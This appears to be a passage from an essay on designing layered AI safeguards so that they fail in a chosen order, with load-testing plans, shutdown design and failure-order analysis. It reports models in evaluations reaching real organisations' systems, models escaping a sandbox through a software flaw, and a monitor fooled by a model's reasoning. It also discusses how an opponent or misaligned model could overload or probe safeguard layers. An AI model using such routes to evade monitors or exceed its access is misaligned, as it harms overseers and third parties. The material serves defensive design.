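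Shutdown also must not depend on the layers it backs up. If only the monitor can trigger it, an agent that deceives the monitor also disables shutdown. People need a way to stop the agent without waiting for an alert, and the system should stop automatically if the monitor stops reporting. The control has to stop every agent at once, because stopping 900 agents by hand at 20 seconds each would take five hours.

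The authority to stop or resume work should be separate too. Under OpenAI's July design, the monitor pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm. The user is well placed to recognise a false alarm but also wants the work finished, and the permission prompt study suggests that many people would just approve. For serious alerts, it would be safer to give the decision to somebody who isn't waiting for the results. That person needs standing permission to stop the work, because the harm could otherwise be done before people agree on whether stopping is worth the disruption.

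People need to use the shutdown control regularly. If nobody uses it for a year, it may be broken for most of that time, and drills can reveal a fault only on the days they are held. A company could instead end every ordinary agent session and training run with the same control it would use in an emergency. Someone would then notice a fault within hours, when a finished job kept running.

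## Testing the order of failure, and what an opponent does to it

A planned order of failure is only a prediction until somebody overloads the stack on purpose and records which layer gives way. The prediction takes one division per layer:

load at which a layer gives way = capacity / share of actions that reach it

Suppose a classifier checks every action and can handle 600 a minute. It escalates 0.5% of them to two human reviewers, who together can handle four cases a minute. The reviewers reach their limit at 4 / 0.005, or 800, actions a minute, so the classifier fails first, as the designer intended. If it refuses all actions beyond 600 a minute, the reviewers never receive more than three cases a minute. But if it escalates 1% of actions, the reviewers reach their limit at 400 actions a minute and fail first, which nobody intended.

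### A test plan

The test should run on a copy of the system that can't reach real data or outside servers. Most of the traffic should be ordinary actions, with some planted dangerous ones whose commands never run. The tester then:

1. raises the load in steps, from normal traffic to at least twice the load at which the first layer gives way
2. returns to normal traffic and switches off one layer at a time
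3. delays each layer's answers, first by less than the time-out and then by more
4. repeats the switching off and the delays with two layers at once

At every step the tester records which layer failed, how many cases the next layer received, how many planted actions got through and how long people took to notice.

The load has to go well past the first failure because the designer is trying to choose how the system behaves beyond that point. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Yanacek describes how Amazon tests its online services. Load shedding means rejecting excess requests so that the service can finish the ones it accepts. Yanacek tells engineers who haven't tested a service far beyond its breaking point to assume that it will fail "in the least desirable way possible". The tests measure goodput, the number of requests per second that the service answers correctly and soon enough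 to be useful. In a good result, goodput levels off near full capacity and stays there as the load keeps rising. If it drops rapidly to zero, the service needs to shed more load.

For a safeguard, goodput should count only correct verdicts that arrive in time. At 900 actions a minute, the invented classifier should still return about 600 verdicts and refuse the other 300. If all 900 checks time out, or if the classifier keeps up by reasoning less and misses most of the planted actions, it isn't the fuse element the designer planned. A test needs about 200 planted actions at each load to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%.

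The designer should write down the expected numbers before the test. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how his former colleagues at an engineering firm tested the missile guidance systems and solar probe instruments they built. They wanted large amounts of data from each test, not just a pass or fail, because a mismatch with their calculations could reveal something the calculations had left out. If the designer expects 300 refusals a minute and the test produces 220, the other 80 actions have gone somewhere unexpected, even if no planted action got through.

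Software that retries failed requests is one likely cause of a mismatch. If three programs in a chain each try a failing request three times, the service at the end can receive 27 attempts for one original request. The classifier may then reach its limit after far fewer original requests than the division predicts.

Two layers need special treatment. A tester can't switch off the refusals trained into a model, but can replace the model with a script that proposes dangerous actions. Yang similarly assumed that the agent was already compromised when testing safeguards. To overload human reviewers, a tester can more easily put fewer people on shift than generate more work. Amazon does the equivalent with servers, removing some from a test environment while keeping traffic constant. Yanacek warns that this doesn't replace a full test, because the services those servers depend on receive no extra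 load.

Nobody can test every combination of faults. Six layers that can each be working, slow or off have 729 possible states. Twelve of those have one faulty layer and 60 have two, so a team could automate tests for all 72 and rerun them whenever it changes the stack. *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, a talk by Mendiratta and fellow speakers, explains that Netflix engineers already run load tests with deliberate faults continuously. Their system also lets requests from waiting users take capacity from less critical traffic. A safeguard stack could do the same with scarce checks, delaying overnight jobs before it delays a developer who is waiting for a result.

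### What to measure while the layer fails

A layer's own records can make an overload look harmless. A classifier may log a correct verdict that arrived after the agent had stopped waiting, so the tester also has to measure what the agent received. Rejected requests can also make response times misleading. If a service rejects 60% of its requests instantly, its median response time is the time it takes to reject one. Yanacek therefore leaves rejected requests out of the response-time figures and uses alarms to detect when a service is rejecting a significant volume of requests.

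Refusals can also hide a shortage of capacity. Some services add servers automatically when their processors are busy, but load shedding may keep processor use just below the level that triggers this. Similarly, if an AI control system refuses every case beyond what its reviewers can handle, the queue always looks manageable and the company might not hire more reviewers. The screen that shows the queue should therefore also show the number of refused cases.

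In a safeguard stack, health checks and commands to stop an agent should never wait behind ordinary work. At Amazon, a server's most important request is the regular check on whether it is still running, because a server that responds too late stops receiving traffic and the remaining servers have to take its share. Yanacek also recommends that a service favour requests that finish a job over requests that start one. For coding agents, this would mean checking the last steps of a half-finished database migration before the first steps of a new one.

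The tester shouldn't tell people when a fault will begin if the test is meant to measure how long they take to notice it. Some tests should use a silent fault, such as a dummy classifier that approves everything. If nobody has noticed by the end of the day, the stack has no working signal for that failure, and the designer has learned this without exposing real data.

### Fallbacks that nobody uses until an emergency

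Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks in its services. Gabrielson had argued against them inside Amazon since 2006, according to a 2019 blog post with the same title. A fallback that runs only in an emergency may go untested for years. By the time it runs, the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works, and the conditions may be very different from those in which they tested it.

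The article's main example is an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The retail website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, sometimes 25 or more on a page. The database that held this information couldn't keep up, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped because they needed the same database. If the servers hadn't fallen back on direct queries, customers would only have seen pages without shipping speeds.

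Switching off one cache in a test would not have revealed the problem, since the database could easily handle requests from one extra server. This is a reason to test two faults at once and to switch off every copy of a layer, not just one. A safeguard stack could fail in the same way if the company had added a safety feature that sent a broken classifier's work to the model that runs the monitor. The extra load could stop the monitor too, and the company would lose both layers.

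Gabrielson recommends running a fallback alongside the main system all the time and treating its answers as equally valid. A service might choose between them at random. That works for shipping speeds, but a safeguard that chose at random would sometimes take the weaker layer's approval over the stronger layer's refusal. Sending a sample of live actions to both and applying the stricter verdict would be safer. At 600 actions a minute, a 1% sample gives the fallback six cases a minute, enough to expose a complete breakdown quickly. The sample can't show whether the fallback could handle all 600, so the company also needs to switch over completely from time to time, preferably when traffic is light and engineers are at work.

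Gabrielson's criticism applies less to a fuse element that only refuses. Where possible, Amazon prefers to return an error and let the calling program handle it, usually by trying again. Failing closed does roughly this, and it has fewer parts that can break than a second model with its own servers and instructions. The agent's reaction to a refusal still needs testing, because the agent may look for another route.

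Another of Amazon's methods conflicts with fast shutdown. Its servers receive login credentials in advance, and these stay valid for many hours, so an interruption in the service that issues them does no immediate harm. For an AI agent, such credentials could delay an emergency stop by hours. A designer can still store a copy of fixed rules next to each agent in advance, but the agent's access should expire quickly.

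### A different model under the same name

A test result describes the stack on the day of the test, and the stack can change afterwards without anyone in the company deciding to change it. While comparing judges, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but found that Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field in each reply that records which model produced it. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection on cloud services and databases, but 32% of those in another collection. Yang draws no conclusion about why this happened.

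Changing the version of the model in a layer can greatly change how much the layer catches. If escalations count as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Yang attributes most of the difference to the version. A company that upgraded its classifier assuming the new version was safer could weaken its stack considerably.

The conditions around a model also matter. Two collections recorded as using Sonnet 4.6 were tested on 379 harmless actions, and the first produced 6 false alarms while the second produced 76. They differed in their instructions and in how the judge received the tasks. The model version is less certain for the first collection, because nobody logged it on each reply. If flags to the human reviewers in the invented stack rose by the same factor, the reviewers would be overwhelmed at about 63 actions a minute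 instead of 800, long before the classifier was busy.

This resembles New Zealand's change to a stronger grade of steel, except that builders could see which grade they had bought. A model's name in a configuration file may be an alias, a label that the provider can point at a new version. Yang requested a judge model from DeepSeek under an alias and could tell only from the replies which version had answered all 1,638 calls. A designer should request a dated version where the provider offers one, log the version on every reply, and rerun the load tests when it changes.

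Growth can also change which safeguard fails first. Anthropic trains its models partly in practice environments that set tasks and score the results automatically. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in spring 2026 the company was creating these environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems began to arise faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use. The freeze capped incoming work, but Anthropic imposed it only after its reviewers had fallen behind.

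### A barrier that was never there

Overload tests assume that the layers exist, but in July 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its barriers did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment, meant that they did. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

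No safeguard was overloaded. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers it uses in released products to measure the models' full abilities. It later admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment, which neither company knew was wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

It was also hard to establish how often this had happened. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though each run had left a detailed transcript.

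Anthropic then checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would also have caught two but missed the most serious. In that case, the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The checks show that the unused layers could have compensated for the missing one, but three incidents can't establish a miss rate, and Anthropic ran the checks after learning what had gone wrong.

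The best defence against a missing barrier is to check that every barrier is in place before work begins. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. This check could be automated by having the environment try to contact a harmless server that the company owns, and starting the run only if the attempt fails. An outside review in 2026 likewise found that parts of OpenAI's internal activity were unmonitored. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

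### An opponent who chooses where to push

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker or a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) may learn which safeguard fails first. If the designer has deliberately made one layer weaker than the rest, either opponent would seem to know which layer to attack.

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) doubts that stacking layers works at all against an intelligent opponent, who can study each layer and aim at its weak point. A sufficiently capable opponent might get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, a government's hackers could defeat any amount of consumer security software by using flaws that nobody else has discovered. OscarD argues that one highly secure layer would be a better investment. Extra layers also make the whole system harder to understand, and their interactions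 may create new weaknesses. Adding a seventh layer would also complicate the test plan by tripling the number of possible states to 2,187.

In a comment on the post, Chris Leong compares weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, replies that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent first one sometimes fails, not as an excuse for weak barriers. OscarD answers that money and staff are limited, so a company still has to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. That is true, but capacity design calls for one layer that gives way in a controlled manner and stronger parts behind it, which is fairly close to what OscarD recommends. A stack without a chosen fuse element also has a weakest layer, but the designer doesn't know which one it is, and an opponent who studies the stack may find out first.

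What the opponent gains depends on whether the fuse element fails open or closed. Suppose a classifier normally misses 10% of dangerous actions and is overloaded 1% of the time. If it fails open and dangerous actions arrive at random, about 10.9% get through. If an opponent can send all of them during an overload, they all get through. If the classifier fails closed, none get through during an overload, so waiting for an overload or causing one doesn't help the opponent get dangerous actions through. Overloading the classifier can at most cause denial of service, meaning that legitimate users can't work.

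An opponent may still benefit indirectly from denial of service if the company responds to a long outage by removing the check. The company can prevent this by deciding in advance what agents may do while the classifier is down and who may suspend the check.

Failing closed does not protect against an opponent who looks for cases the classifier misjudges, because the classifier still returns a verdict. OscarD's objection holds here, and the designer has to rely on hard limits behind the classifier, such as account permissions, that the wording of a request cannot change.

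But software enforces these limits, and software has flaws. Anthropic began its search in July because OpenAI had disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. An opponent can't argue its way past a hard limit, but a skilled one may exploit a flaw in the software that enforces it. The designer should put the most effort into the few controls that enforce these limits and assume that a very capable opponent might still defeat them.

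A stack also has to handle many accidents and honest mistakes. The agent that misunderstood "clean up old branches" wasn't trying to defeat any safeguard, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had pursued an aim of its own or tried to evade oversight. Failing in a chosen order helps in such cases even if the stack can't stop a determined attacker. The line between mistakes and attacks isn't always clear, though. A hostile model might have misled Anthropic's monitor just as one model's reasoning did, apparently unintentionally, so a designer can't assume that honest errors will leave the monitoring intact.

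### What high-reliability engineering can offer

In Byrnes's account of high-reliability engineering, engineers know exactly what a device has to do and under what conditions. A sensor, for instance, must report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated error, as long as the temperature and vibration stay within limits. The engineers also understand how the device works well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, including the chance that a part fails. Even then, hardly anyone relies on the device until it has passed a realistic test at full scale.

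Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do what the most capable people do. Suppose an AGI were asked to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, even Bezos couldn't have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do in situations that nobody had foreseen.

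Byrnes objects to specifying only what the AGI must not do, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list that it followed to the letter. If it followed the spirit of the list instead, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it would obey either.

Byrnes still thinks developers need the engineering. The solar probe's instruments had to work the first time they entered the sun's outer atmosphere, and AGI will also meet conditions that no safe test can reproduce. Byrnes considers deep understanding and careful testing the minimum for getting such a system right at the first attempt, but says nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes part of this. It calls for structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe, but acknowledges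 that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

In a comment on the post, one reader suggests aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks. Byrnes replies by distinguishing reliability from robustness. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain would be reliable under the test conditions but not robust to changes in them. Byrnes thinks language models are much stronger in reliability than in robustness.

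The narrower aim is more promising for a safeguard stack than for AGI as a whole. An engineer can specify that no account may delete more than ten branches an hour, or that every agent must lose access within a minute of a stop command, and can test both thoroughly, but can't specify what counts as a user's consent in every conversation. High-reliability methods therefore suit the hard limits and the shutdown system better than the classifier's verdicts on hard cases. Like Byrnes's car, which was tested on a dry track and then driven in the rain, the classifier will still face conditions that its tests didn't cover.

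### The four conditions of capacity design

Capacity design assumes that there is an upper limit to what the fuse element passes on, that engineers can measure the strength of the parts, that the load isn't directed at weak points, and that damage is visible.

A safeguard stack can meet the condition of an upper bound only if the designer builds one, by capping the reviewers' queue and limiting what accounts can do. Both limits hold only while the software that enforces them works, so the test plan needs to try to exceed them.

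Designers can measure the strength of the layers, but the measurements don't stay accurate as long as those for steel. The miss rates and false alarm rates Yang measured changed with the model version and with how the judges received their tasks. The comparison between kinds of layers was more stable. In every repeat of the experiment, fixed rules and a judge failed together less often than two judges did. Designers can therefore be more confident about which kind of layer to put behind the classifier than about how many cases it will miss. Any calculation that depends on the exact rate needs new measurements of the versions in use.

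The assumption that the load isn't aimed at weak points holds for accidents, outages and ordinary surges, but not for attackers and possibly not for misaligned models. Engineers make columns stronger by some factor to allow for unlucky combinations of earthquake shaking, but no such factor is enough against an opponent who keeps searching until something works. Protection against such an opponent comes from account limits and shutdown rather than from the order in which the other layers fail.

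Some kinds of failure are easier to notice than others. When a classifier that fails closed goes down, the outage is obvious, but only planted cases or a later review will reveal its misjudgements. A missing barrier can be harder still to notice. The one in Anthropic's tests was found only because another company's disclosure prompted a search.
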